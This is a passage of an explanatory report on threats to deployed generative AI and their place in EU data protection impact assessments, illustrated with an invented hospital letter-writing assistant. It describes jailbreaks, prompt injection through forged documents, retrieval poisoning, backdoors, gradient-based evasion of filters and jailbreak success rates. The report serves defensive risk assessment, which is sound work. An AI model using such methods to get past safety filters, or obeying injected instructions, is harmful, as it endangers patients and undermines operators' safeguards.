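# Attacks on deployed generative AI: a STRIDE-style threat table and its use in data protection assessments

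## Deployed generative AI, threat modelling and data protection assessments: the basics

Attacks on deployed generative AI are deliberate attempts to misuse an AI system while it is in service, mostly through text input from people or documents. Generative AI models produce text, images or other content after training on a large collection of examples. In April 2022 the laboratory of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published a short classification of attacks on AI systems. *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, applied it to generative AI. The classification divides attacks on a system in service into manipulation of its behaviour and exfiltration of what it holds. Set out as a table, it serves as a checklist of threats.

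The same attacks matter in data protection law because these systems hold information about people. An organisation in the EU that plans a risky use of personal data must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that describes what could go wrong. ANSSI leaves personal data out of its guide because the subject is outside the agency's expertise, and refers readers to the CNIL and other bodies. Anyone who uses the threat table in a DPIA must therefore work out separately how each attack would affect the people in the data.

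### An invented hospital assistant

How much an attack matters depends heavily on the system it hits, so this report uses one example system throughout. The system is invented and isn't based on any real hospital or product.

A hospital runs an assistant that drafts letters to patients. The assistant uses a general-purpose language model, a program that an outside company trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The hospital then fine-tuned the model, which means it trained the model further on a smaller, more specific collection of text. This collection was 40,000 of the hospital's own past discharge letters, which summarise a patient's stay and treatment. The assistant takes the facts for each new letter from current patient files. About 600 staff use the full version. Patients have a restricted version that answers questions about their own letters, looks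 only in the logged-in patient's file, and cannot send or change anything. Both versions use the same fine-tuned model, so both depend on training from all 40,000 letters.

### The path of one request

ANSSI distinguishes the AI model, which is the neural network and its parameters, from the AI system, which includes everything an application builds around the model. The parameters are mostly weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Most of the steps in handling a request take place outside the model.

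Suppose a doctor asks for a letter to a patient who went home yesterday after a hip operation. The doctor's words are the user prompt. The hospital's software puts a system prompt in front of them, which contains the operator's standing instructions about tone, length and what the letter must never contain. The software then searches the retrieval store, a collection of documents that in this case holds the current patient files. The store is usually a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that the software can find passages close in meaning to the request. The software copies the best matches into the prompt, and an input filter may check the combined prompt for malicious requests.

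The model receives nothing until this point. It then processes the instructions, the doctor's request and the extracts from the file as one continuous text, and generates the letter. An output filter checks the draft for content that should not leave the system. Connected tools, which ANSSI calls plugins, can then act on the draft. One saves it to the patient's record, and another passes it to the hospital's mail system once the doctor has approved it. Meanwhile, the software logs the exchange. ANSSI presents this kind of layout as an example rather than a standard, and many systems lack one or more of these parts.

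The step where the software assembles the prompt deserves the most attention. Ordinary programs treat outside input as data, whereas a language model takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains. A referral letter from another clinic, once in the patient's file, reaches the model through the same channel as the hospital's own rules. If someone has written an instruction into that letter, nothing in the format reliably makes the model ignore it. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right.

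Personal data turns up at almost every point on this path. EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions, locates it in the datasets for training, testing and validation, in prompts, in outputs, and in the model itself where the model has memorised training data. For the hospital assistant the picture is roughly this:

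| Point on the path | Personal data there | What an outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The patient's name and whatever else the doctor types | Anyone with a login can write prompts, but not normally read other people's |
| System prompt | Usually none | Hidden from view, though the model processes it with every request |
| Retrieval store | Current patient files | Passages that surface in answers; also a way in, for anyone whose documents end up in a file |
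| Model weights | Possible traces of the 40,000 letters | Answers only, unless someone steals or publishes the weights |
| Output | The letter, including anything the model has inferred | Whoever receives the letter or uses the patient version |
| Connected tools | Addresses, records, outgoing mail | Nothing directly, but a manipulated model may issue commands to them |
| Logs | Copies of prompts, file extracts and answers | Nothing without a break-in or a mistake in access rights |

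The weights are the hardest entry to judge, because nobody can look up a patient in them. If a supplier says that its model contains no personal data, the EDPS advises institutions to ask which controls support the claim. The EDPS considers a model anonymous only if, for every person concerned, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone extracts their personal data from the model and an insignificant likelihood that queries produce such data, intentionally or not.

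Microsoft wants operators to log prompts and context, because without these logs nobody can trace an incident to its cause. But in a hospital, the logs become a second store of patient data, often less closely guarded than the first.

According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the French authority considers the most likely risks at present to lie in components other than the model, such as backups, interfaces and communications. For example, an intruder could copy an unprotected backup of the patient files without prompting the model.

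### Phases, access and security aims

ANSSI divides the life of a generative AI system into three phases. In the training phase, developers build the model from selected data. For the hospital, this phase includes both the outside company's original training and the later fine-tuning on discharge letters. In the deployment phase, engineers integrate the model into the organisation's systems and test it. The production phase, also called the inference phase, begins when users get access. The phases can take place in different environments, such as a public cloud for training and the hospital's own machines for production. They can also repeat, since a new version of the model usually goes through fine-tuning again, but seldom through the whole training phase.

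The EDPS and ANSSI define "deployment" differently. The EDPS uses only two phases, development and deployment, and counts everything to do with using a model as deployment. ANSSI's deployment phase ends before the first real user arrives. A hospital that takes its security rules from ANSSI and its privacy rules from the EDPS can easily assign a measure to the wrong phase.

Training and production are not fully separate, because some systems train later versions on what users type, as the EDPS notes. A question that a patient asks in March could then leave traces in the weights of the version deployed in June.

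An attacker's options depend on how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, like a patient who types questions and reads answers. With white-box access, the attacker also knows the model's architecture and weights, like a hospital engineer with a copy of the files. Some interfaces give intermediate access by returning the probabilities that the model gave to each word along with the text. The level of access can also change. ANSSI points out that knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters may help an attacker with other attacks, such as data exfiltration, so a theft of weights can be harmful in itself and also make further attacks easier.

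Security specialists describe what they protect under three headings. Confidentiality means that only the right people see information. For a generative system, ANSSI includes training datasets, user queries, model parameters and additional internal data under this heading. Integrity means that nobody changes the data or the system's behaviour without authority. It fails, for example, when a letter contains the wrong dose because someone tampered with the file or steered the model. Availability means that the system works when people need it. ANSSI adds traceability, the ability to account for what happened and who did it, which matters once an investigation starts.

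### Threat modelling and the six letters of STRIDE

Threat modelling is a structured way to examine a system's design for what an attacker could do to it, preferably before the system is built. Microsoft made it a core part of its development process after early security problems in its products, according to *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter.

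Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* sets out the procedure. The team writes down what the system does and who uses it, then lists the assets, the things of value that need protection, from medical images to customer trust. The team draws a data-flow diagram, a sketch of the main components with arrows for the data that passes between them, and marks the trust boundaries, where data moves from a less trusted area to a more trusted one. In the hospital, one boundary is between a patient's browser and the hospital network. Another, easier to overlook, is between a document from outside and the prompt. The team then asks what could go wrong at each element of the diagram and records the threats and the measures against them.

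STRIDE is a memory aid for that last step. Packt's *Reviewing the STRIDE threat model and use cases* credits it to two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. Each letter stands for a type of threat, and the definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*:

- Spoofing is the use of someone else's identity, as when a thief logs in to a webmail account with a stolen password.
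- Tampering is malicious change to data, for example an unauthorised edit to a balance in a bank's database.
- Repudiation is the denial of an action that nobody can prove. A customer insists that a parcel never came, and the shop has no signed receipt.
- Information disclosure exposes data to people who should not have it; an employee opens a salary file that the server ought to have locked.
- Denial of service keeps legitimate users out, typically by flooding a web server until it stops responding.
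- Elevation of privilege gives a user powers beyond their role, as when an ordinary account holder exploits a bug to become an administrator.

Tampering is an attack on integrity, information disclosure on confidentiality, and denial of service on availability. Spoofing concerns who someone is, repudiation concerns what they did, and elevation of privilege concerns what they are allowed to do.

STRIDE helps beginners who might otherwise forget a whole category of threat, but Microsoft warns that it can miss serious design flaws and does not replace thinking like an attacker. Its six categories are also harder to apply to AI because they date from a time when software kept commands and data apart. Microsoft now acknowledges that AI creates attack surfaces that fit the classic threat models poorly, which is a good reason for a table made for AI.

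### What a data protection impact assessment is

A DPIA examines the same system for risks to the people whose data it uses. CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024) describes it as a way to map and assess the risks of a use of personal data and to plan how to reduce them to an acceptable level. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out the duty in Article 35, *Data protection impact assessment*. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must complete the assessment before processing starts whenever the planned processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

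The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists large-scale processing of special categories of data, which include health data, among the legal grounds for a DPIA, so the hospital almost certainly needs one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted this version in March 2026 for public consultation. For less obvious cases, the board has nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and innovative technology. The CNIL presumes that a DPIA is due when at least two of the nine apply. The assistant shows all four named here, and the CNIL gives language tools for clinical use as an example of a use that can count as innovative.

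According to the CNIL, an organisation that uses a supplier's AI system as controller must still carry out its own DPIA, though it can base this on a template DPIA if the supplier offers one. Fine-tuning a model on 40,000 discharge letters already involves processing health data, so the hospital must carry out its assessment before fine-tuning, not just before launch. It must then revise the assessment as the system and its risks change.

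Data protection law may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position on simpler data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The package would amend the GDPR, and negotiations over it come next. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data.

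The CNIL's method for assessing risks is built around feared events, the things that must not happen to personal data. CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) names three: illegitimate access, unwanted modification and disappearance. Its examples of disappearance include allergies that no longer appear in a medical record. Severity is how much harm a feared event could do to the people concerned. Likelihood is how feasible the event is, given the system's weaknesses and the abilities of whoever might exploit them. CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2015) joins these into a chain from a source of risk, through a weakness, to a feared event and its effect on people. In the hospital, a curious patient could gain illegitimate access by wording questions to the restricted version so that the model reproduces part of another person's discharge letter. The severity depends on what the letter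 reveals and who learns of it, and the likelihood depends on how much the model has memorised and how skilfully the patient asks.

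## How the threat table sorts attacks, and how it relates to STRIDE

The threat table comes from CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), a dossier of three articles by the authority's innovation laboratory, LINC. The first classifies attacks on AI systems, and the others cover risk analysis and protective measures. LINC sorts each attack by when it happens, in training or in production, and by what the attacker wants: manipulation, infection or exfiltration.

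| | Manipulation | Infection | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training phase | (none) | Poisoning; backdoors | Membership inference; model inversion; model extraction |
| Production phase | Evasion; reprogramming; denial of service | (none) | The same three attacks |

Manipulation attacks use malicious input to make a running system misbehave. The attacker may disguise an input so that the system misjudges it (evasion), give the model a different task (reprogramming) or overload it (denial of service). Infection attacks corrupt what the model learns. Poisoning uses false or hostile training data, and a backdoor is a hidden reaction that the attacker can trigger later. Exfiltration attacks take information out of the system. An attacker can work out whether someone's record was in the training data (membership inference), reconstruct data from the model's answers (model inversion) or copy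 the model itself (model extraction).

The two empty cells follow from these definitions. An attacker cannot mislead a system that isn't running yet, and infection works through training. Exfiltration requires only a model that has already learned something. For example, a contractor testing an early version of the hospital's assistant during fine-tuning could try to extract passages from discharge letters, months before any patient logs in.

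Without the training row, the infection column is empty, which leaves the production table with two families of three attacks each. This shorter table is convenient for an organisation that buys a finished model, but it omits attacks that begin in training and do their damage in production. In one of ANSSI's scenarios, an attacker poisons the training data so that a specific query triggers a malicious action once the system is in service. The hospital faces this risk from both its own fine-tuning and the outside company's original training. ANSSI warns that an untrusted supplier could build such a reaction into the model, and suggests auditing the model or keeping it out of critical applications.

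LINC published the table seven months before ChatGPT came out, and parts of it are dated. Its examples of evasion come mainly from computer vision, where a tiny change to an image can completely change a model's output. It has no separate entry for prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads. The closest entry is reprogramming.

In an older text, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, tells readers with a generative model to ignore two of the six attacks, evasion and model inversion. That would be a mistake for the hospital, at least if the two terms have their broader meanings, because the assistant has filters that an attacker can fool and its model may have memorised parts of the discharge letters.

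### ANSSI's version for generative AI

ANSSI adopted the three families in April 2024 and reworded them for systems that answer questions. In the manipulation family, LINC lists techniques, while ANSSI lists results: unexpected responses, dangerous actions and denial of service. Dangerous actions become realistic when a model can operate other software, as the hospital assistant does when it passes letters to the mail system.

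ANSSI added user data to the targets of exfiltration, alongside training data and the model's parameters, so the questions that patients type now count. It also describes exfiltration as theft from a system in production, which leaves out the training phase included in LINC's table. Adding user data exposes a gap in the six-attack table, because someone can steal another patient's conversation from a running system without using membership inference, model inversion or model extraction.

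ANSSI's other addition is the traceability requirement, but none of the attacks in either version of the table targets traceability.

ANSSI also gives six example scenarios, not all of which fit its categories. Poisoned training data and a backdoor planted in the development environment are clearly infection. Hostile queries that extract data or exhaust the service fall under exfiltration and manipulation. In another scenario, an attacker takes over an external test service before launch and sends false results into the integration process. This belongs to ANSSI's deployment phase, for which LINC's table has no row. ANSSI also describes an attacker who controls an outside resource that the system consults or a plugin that it uses. The effect is manipulation, but ANSSI defines manipulation as an attack by malicious query, and this attack doesn't arrive as one.

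### The six attacks in STRIDE terms

Neither LINC's table nor ANSSI's definitions use the letters of STRIDE, and no data protection authority appears to have published the table as a STRIDE table. The EDPB's explainer for its 2026 DPIA template lets organisations choose their own method. The threats it gives as examples (linking, identifying, inaccuracy and data disclosure) are closer to those in LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats, than to those in STRIDE. The pairing below is therefore an unofficial comparison of two independent schemes.

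| Attack | Closest STRIDE category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Tampering, spoofing or elevation of privilege | Poor: the attacker changes only their own input |
| Reprogramming | Elevation of privilege, sometimes tampering | Partial: it depends on what the model can do |
| Denial of service | Denial of service | Good |
| Membership inference | Information disclosure | Good |
| Model inversion | Information disclosure | Good |
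| Model extraction | Information disclosure | Good |

All exfiltration attacks count as information disclosure in STRIDE, but they would affect patients very differently. Someone who finds out that a woman's letter was among the 40,000 letters learns that she stayed in this hospital, and someone who recovers the letter may learn her diagnosis. A copied model may harm nobody until the thief uses it to prepare further attacks.

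Manipulation is harder to place in STRIDE. Evasion isn't clearly tampering, because the attacker may alter only text that they are free to write. Suppose a patient, without editing a record or stealing a login, gets a forbidden request past the input filter by phrasing it innocently. One analyst might call this spoofing, because the patient disguises a hostile request as a harmless one. Another might call it elevation of privilege, because the patient gets past a restriction. Reprogramming is elevation of privilege if the model can do things that the attacker can't, such as sending letters from the hospital's address. But a patient who only gets the assistant to write poems gains little more than free computing time.

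The table has no row for repudiation, so anyone who wants to include that threat has to add one. A doctor could deny having approved a letter with the wrong dose, and without logs nobody could prove otherwise. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, describes non-repudiation as a principle that can apply more narrowly than confidentiality, integrity and availability but may be just as important where it does apply. ANSSI's traceability requirement covers much of what non-repudiation does.

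The table also omits ordinary spoofing. A thief with a nurse's password can read patient files without using any of the six attacks. This omission is reasonable in a table of attacks specific to AI. But ANSSI stresses that a generative AI system is first of all a standard business application and needs the same basic protection as any other, and STRIDE remains useful for that protection.

It can also help with the AI part, according to *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, a blog post from the threat modelling consultancy Shostack + Friends. The post recommends first settling whether an organisation trains its own model, operates someone else's or calls one through an outside company's interface. An organisation that calls an outside company's model, for example, has to consider what information each call discloses.

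### Poisoning a system in use

The retrieval store undermines the division between training and production. Suppose someone gets a forged referral letter into a patient's file while the assistant is in service, and the letter falsely states that the patient tolerates penicillin. The software copies the passage into the prompt, and the next letter to the patient repeats the error.

The attacker corrupts stored data once, without sending the system a malicious query, and the corruption then affects answers to people who did nothing unusual. In practice, this works much like infection, but it doesn't meet either French definition of infection because training ended long ago and the weights haven't changed.

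Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by a working group of French AI and cybersecurity specialists, recognises that attackers can corrupt a retrieval store both during training and during use. The group counts converting documents into vectors as part of the training phase, but notes that operators can load new documents continuously. In its advice on leaks, OWASP counts retrieved documents as input data. On that view, the forged letter is a hostile input and belongs under manipulation.

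Either label is defensible, but a production table is incomplete without an entry for poisoned live data. "Infection in production" is the most natural description of this attack. In a DPIA, the attack leads to the feared event of unwanted modification, whichever family the hospital assigns it to.

The repair still depends on whether the poisoned data is in the weights or in stored documents. If it has shaped the weights, the operator may have to retrain the model. Hub France IA points out that with a retrieval store, the system can identify the document behind a wrong answer, and staff can correct it. How far the damage spreads depends on what the store contains. A forged letter in one patient's file mainly endangers that patient, but a forged passage in a shared treatment guideline could affect everyone's letters.

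Systems that learn from their users give attackers another way to cause infection in production. Hub France IA rates how easy an attack is by the time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access it requires, each on a scale from 1 to 3. Altering the retraining data of a public chatbot gets the maximum score on all five. ANSSI recommends banning retraining in production, which blocks this route but does not protect the retrieval store.

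The French authorities continue to take poisoning seriously. CERT-FR, ANSSI's incident response team, puts it first in the chapter on threats to AI systems in its review of 2025, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026).

### Other ways to sort the same attacks

The best-known American taxonomy is NIST AI 100-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hub France IA explains that the 2023 edition has four dimensions: the learning method and phase, and the attacker's objective, abilities and knowledge of the system. The attacker's objective may be to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise confidentiality or, with generative AI, abuse the model for unintended purposes. NIST revised this edition in 2025.

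A patient who uses the assistant to write spam commits abuse in this sense, while one who floods it with requests attacks availability. LINC puts both under manipulation. NIST's division makes it easier to see which protection has failed. NIST also considers what the attacker knows and can do, which helps in estimating how likely an attack is.

NIST also has a wider view of privacy attacks. *Privacy attacks on AI systems*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists data reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and property inference. Property inference, which has no row in the CNIL table, means working out a general fact about the training data, such as the share of the hospital's discharge letters that mention addiction. Such a fact could stigmatise a group of patients even if the attacker never identifies any of them.

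Hub France IA sorts attacks first by phase, then by family, then by specific attack. Its simplified version has three families: poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks, which exploit access to the model. Prompt injection comes under evasion. The oracle family includes membership inference, data extraction and excessive consumption of resources, so it groups denial of service with data theft. The French version that Hub France IA (2026) published in February calls the evasion family "manipulation". Two suppliers could tell a hospital that they have tested for evasion and mean different things by the word.

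The white paper's scores need similar care. Hub France IA calculates the impact of an attack as the average of its effects on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, each scored from 1 to 3, and leaves out any criterion that doesn't apply. Suppose a leak exposes psychiatric letters while the assistant otherwise works normally. Confidentiality scores 3, and if the other three criteria each score 1, the average is (1 + 1 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds up to 2, or medium.

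A DPIA can't adopt that result, because its severity rating depends on the harm to patients, which is no smaller if the assistant still works. Hub France IA tells readers to adapt the scale, and says the scale doesn't account for organisations with a legal reason to put confidentiality first.

### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

Two separate teams have adapted STRIDE to AI under the same name. Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published the earlier version in 2021. According to the summary in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), it begins with the assets involved in data collection, training and deployment. For each type of asset, they define how it can fail, then derive threats from the loss of a property such as authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. A hospital analyst using this method might start with discharge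 letters and consider what could happen if someone forged, altered or exposed them.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, start from the six letters and give each a new meaning:

- Spoofing becomes the impersonation of a trusted model service, for instance to collect users' prompts.
- Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models.
- Repudiation becomes loss of provenance, as when someone disables the logs and nobody can trace a harmful answer to its cause.
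- Information disclosure becomes model inversion.
- Denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources.
- Elevation of privilege becomes the bypassing of a model's safety training.

This version includes infection and restores the repudiation row that the CNIL table lacks, but its six new meanings don't include evasion, membership inference or model extraction.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their framework on one chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small language model. The chatbot ran in an isolated test environment, answered questions about a fictional company's products and took customer emails into its prompt. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five types of attack, and ran each prompt three times, for a total of 150 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers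 judged the answers and settled disagreements by consensus.

The researchers then used software to strip markup from retrieved documents, and they added markers to the prompt to separate retrieved text from instructions. The success rate of the attacks fell from 80% to 15%. On five-point scales, likelihood fell from 4 to 2 and impact stayed at 5, so the risk score, which multiplies the two, fell from 20 to 10.

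The percentages look rounded, since 15% of 150 attempts would be 22.5. The paper does not explain why the success rate of direct jailbreaks (requests meant to get past a model's safeguards) fell from 70% to 10% even though both protections deal with retrieved documents. Perhaps the new system prompt changed more than the paper describes.

The test suggests that simple measures can help protect a small model against a fixed set of prompts. It can't show how well the protections would work against attackers who knew about them and adapted. It also can't show what the framework contributed, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE or another method, and a competent engineer might have added the same two protections without any framework.

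### Threats that STRIDE analysts miss

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Scandariato and colleagues found STRIDE relatively time-consuming and prone to false negatives, meaning threats that analysts miss. The study predates today's generative AI, so it doesn't show which AI threats people would overlook.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three AI threat modelling methods to a company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports with the help of language models. They compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on such models.

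One of the three methods, the AI-as-a-Service framework, is based on STRIDE. Using it, the team identified poisoning, model inversion, evasion, membership inference and model extraction, but missed prompt injection in all four processes they examined, even though the system takes in emails and attachments from outside. With each of the other two methods, they identified prompt injection in all four. None of the three methods led them to identify excessive agency, where a model can take harmful actions because of a faulty or manipulated output, and none included a catalogue of supply-chain threats specific to generative AI.

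Nearly all the attacks that the STRIDE-based method found are also in LINC's classification, so an analyst working through the 2022 attack names in the French table could easily miss prompt injection too, unless the entry for reprogramming explicitly includes it. However, the trial covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which OWASP risks. They measured how much of the list their findings covered and didn't attack the system to see which threats were real.

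Seven of the company's developers read the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, which has a software tool and draws on outside databases of known attacks. They considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One wrote about data leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers also asked for templates and checklists, which supports using a short threat table, provided someone keeps it up to date.

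Written descriptions of a system and its threats may also help people check whether a STRIDE analysis is complete. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that Mbaka and colleagues (2025) found such descriptions sometimes more useful for this than data-flow diagrams. The hospital needs a written description of the assistant for its DPIA anyway, so its security team can use the same text to look for missing threats.

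## Evasion: inputs that make the system misjudge

Evasion means altering an input so that a model, or a filter around it, misjudges that input. Researchers first studied it on classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories, such as "spam" or "not spam". The hospital's assistant writes letters, but its input and output filters are classifiers, so the early research applies to them directly.

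In the classic form of the attack, a person sees nothing wrong with the altered input, or nothing important. CNIL's laboratory compares it to an optical illusion for machines and collects examples from the physical world. Researchers used specially printed glasses to make a face recognition system identify the actress Reese Witherspoon as Russell Crowe. Others put graffiti-like marks on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

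### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to compute such an input, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

x is the original input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient, ∇ₓ L, gives for each pixel how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The attacker changes the brightness of every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The result, x′, is an adversarial example.

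The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose the hospital has a simple filter that blocks outgoing scans showing patient data. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results and blocks the scan if the total is above zero. One scan has 10,000 pixels and a total of 1.5, so the filter blocks it.

An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the scan goes out. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.02.

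In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The combined effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel, ε, stays tiny.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. A small neural network trained on all ten digits misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An operator who relies on low confidence to flag errors would have missed nearly all of these.

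They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation is disputed. It assumes that the network behaves linearly around the image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the small step from an image to its altered version crosses many regions with different linear behaviour. The method clearly works on deep networks, but why it works is less settled than the sum above suggests.

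### Transfer from one model to another

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and a patient who only uses the system through a browser doesn't have them. But adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input made to fool one model also fools another. The CNIL's laboratory notes that this can happen even when the two models have different architectures and training data. An attacker with only black-box access can therefore prepare the input on a freely downloadable model and send it to the closed one.

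Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to models learning similar things from the same task. When their neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Transfer attacks still work on current multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures and altered the first in each pair so that a model would describe it as the second. They succeeded 66.7% of the time on average across five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photo of a pizza as elephants.

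Such rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the best attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the time on slightly older closed models under a strict threshold, a similarity score of 0.9. The models and attacks differ, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The strict threshold may also be unsuitable for a hospital. If the assistant had to describe a photo of a wound, an incorrect description could harm the patient even if it didn't resemble the attacker's target image.

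### Evasion when the output is text

An attacker can distort the judgements of a model that writes text, even though the model outputs no label to change. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets past those refusals. Operators add separate filters, so the attacker may also need to make a filter misjudge the request, the answer or both.

Words are harder to alter by formula than pixels because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and they consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. Attackers more often try many wordings and keep the ones that work, using search software, another language model or their own ingenuity.

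Text attacks transfer too, though less well to better-protected models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the strongest attack succeeded 46.67% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5, where the earlier attacks in the comparison failed completely.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but this gives defenders little protection when the model is strong, because the attacker keeps most of its capability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

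### Whether a jailbreak belongs in this cell

There are good reasons to put jailbreaks elsewhere in the table. By the CNIL's definition, an evasion input looks almost identical to an unaltered copy, but most jailbreaks look strange to a reader. NIST separates misuse from evasion, and a blog post from the technology company Cisco gives direct prompting to get past a model's defences as an example of misuse. OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI security, also separates evasion from prompt injection.

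Jailbreaks can be counted as evasion because the attacker's wording causes the model or a filter to misjudge whether a request is acceptable. The misread stop sign is the same kind of failure. Nasr and colleagues likewise treat jailbreaks as a new instance of the problem that researchers had already studied with images. Close resemblance to the original input matters when a human onlooker might notice the change, but a chatbot conversation usually has no onlooker.

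It is better to record the bypass under evasion and whatever the attacker gains from it under a second heading. If a patient gets past a refusal and the model reproduces part of someone else's discharge letter, the hospital should record the bypass as evasion and the leak as training data extraction. If the patient gets the assistant to write advertising instead, the second entry is reprogramming. The two entries call for different measures, because a stronger filter would not remove patient letters from the weights, nor would removing them fix the filter.

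Some cases remain unclear. A prompt that persuades the model that different rules apply, without disguising the request at all, is closer to reprogramming.

### Adversarial training and filters

The oldest defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave normal and altered images equal weight in training. The network's error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. They tested the network on the same type of attack they had used in training, which favours the defence.

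Developers also train language models on known jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues attacked one such defence against jailbreaks, Circuit Breakers, and succeeded in 100% of their test cases. They argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones.

Separate filters have improved more visibly, especially in blocking fewer legitimate users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic filter that withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks by human testers but refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude website, which would have made it unusable.

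*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more practical successor, also from Anthropic. A classifier that needs very little compute checks the model's internal values during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more. The second classifier assesses the question and the answer together, because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own.

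Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about weapons. In a month's trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those flags were probably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be lower.

A hospital can't assume it would get the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and letters about infections, toxins and drug doses may resemble those requests more than ordinary chat does.

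### Stacking several filters

Operators often combine filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out when this works. If two filters check the same input and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

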